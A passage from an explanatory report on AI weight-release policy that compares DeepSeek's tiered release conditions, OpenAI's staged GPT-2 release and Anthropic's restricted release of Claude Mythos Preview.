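On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, whose popularity depends largely on its open models, published conditions for releasing future weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will assess four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will give each model a level in each area. The table combines TechNode's account with one from the business site Inc. Russia.

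| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best closed ones | Further analysis and safeguards, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines |

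If a model at L3 fails, DeepSeek can delay it, replace it or remove some of its abilities. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model on the company's website does not cover releasing its weights. DeepSeek will test downloadable models without its hosted service's filters, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. This is the right test for an open release, and it follows the same reasoning as the larger H in the earlier example.

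The levels have a weakness, because they depend on what other companies have released. A model that matches today's best closed models in cyberattacks would be at L3. A year later, when better closed models exist, a model with the same ability could be at L2, or at L1 once someone publishes a stronger open model. It would be just as useful to a criminal, and defences might not have improved. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this.

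DeepSeek also judges its own models. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. It also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

The Chinese government may have influenced the policy as much as safety research did. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and Ding and Anderson report that several companies then limited their releases. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release. A company can also earn more from a model if customers have to pay to use it on the company's servers.

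Whatever the motive, these decisions weaken the claim that Chinese companies will publish anything they can build. The policy has not yet kept any model from the public, so it will first be tested when DeepSeek has an L3 model that it wants to publish.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to delay releasing a model's weights. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth that size. It feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

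OpenAI wanted time to look for misuse and to let others study the risks. Each version gave it evidence about the next. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. When it published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

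OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model may have prevented some abuse, or the model may have been too weak to be worth abusing. The second explanation seems more likely, because no documented wave of abuse followed the full release. Waiting much longer would also have served no purpose, because in August 2019 two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The main drawback of the delay was that outside researchers had to wait for the full model.

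### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on much stronger evidence. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and AISI had seen it take over a simulated company network. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before criminals had anything comparable. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Anthropic still had not made it generally available.

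| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Fake news, spam and abuse | Attacks on widely used software |
| Who had access at first | Anyone, to a small version | Selected organisations, to the full model |
| Purpose of the delay | Study the model and watch for misuse | Let defenders repair flaws |
| How it ended | OpenAI published the full weights after nine months | Still restricted in November 2026 |
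| Best evidence of an effect | A detector and studies of misuse | Repaired software |

Mythos Preview shows that a delay can reduce harm without changing the model. Defenders used the time to lower H in the earlier rule, with some success. Mozilla said that one update to its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that an early version of the model had found. Those fixes protect Firefox users whichever model an attacker has.

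The head start had limits. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorised people had gained access to the model through a contractor. In June, Anthropic released the newer Fable 5 to the public, with filters against dangerous requests. In July, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in a software store that many companies use, so three months of repairs had left many flaws for attackers to find.

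Nobody has measured how many attacks the restriction prevented. Researchers could take the flaws that Anthropic's partners repaired and check how many later appeared in criminals' tools, and how many organisations had installed the repairs by then. If criminals found many of the same flaws after most organisations had updated, the restriction would have prevented attacks.
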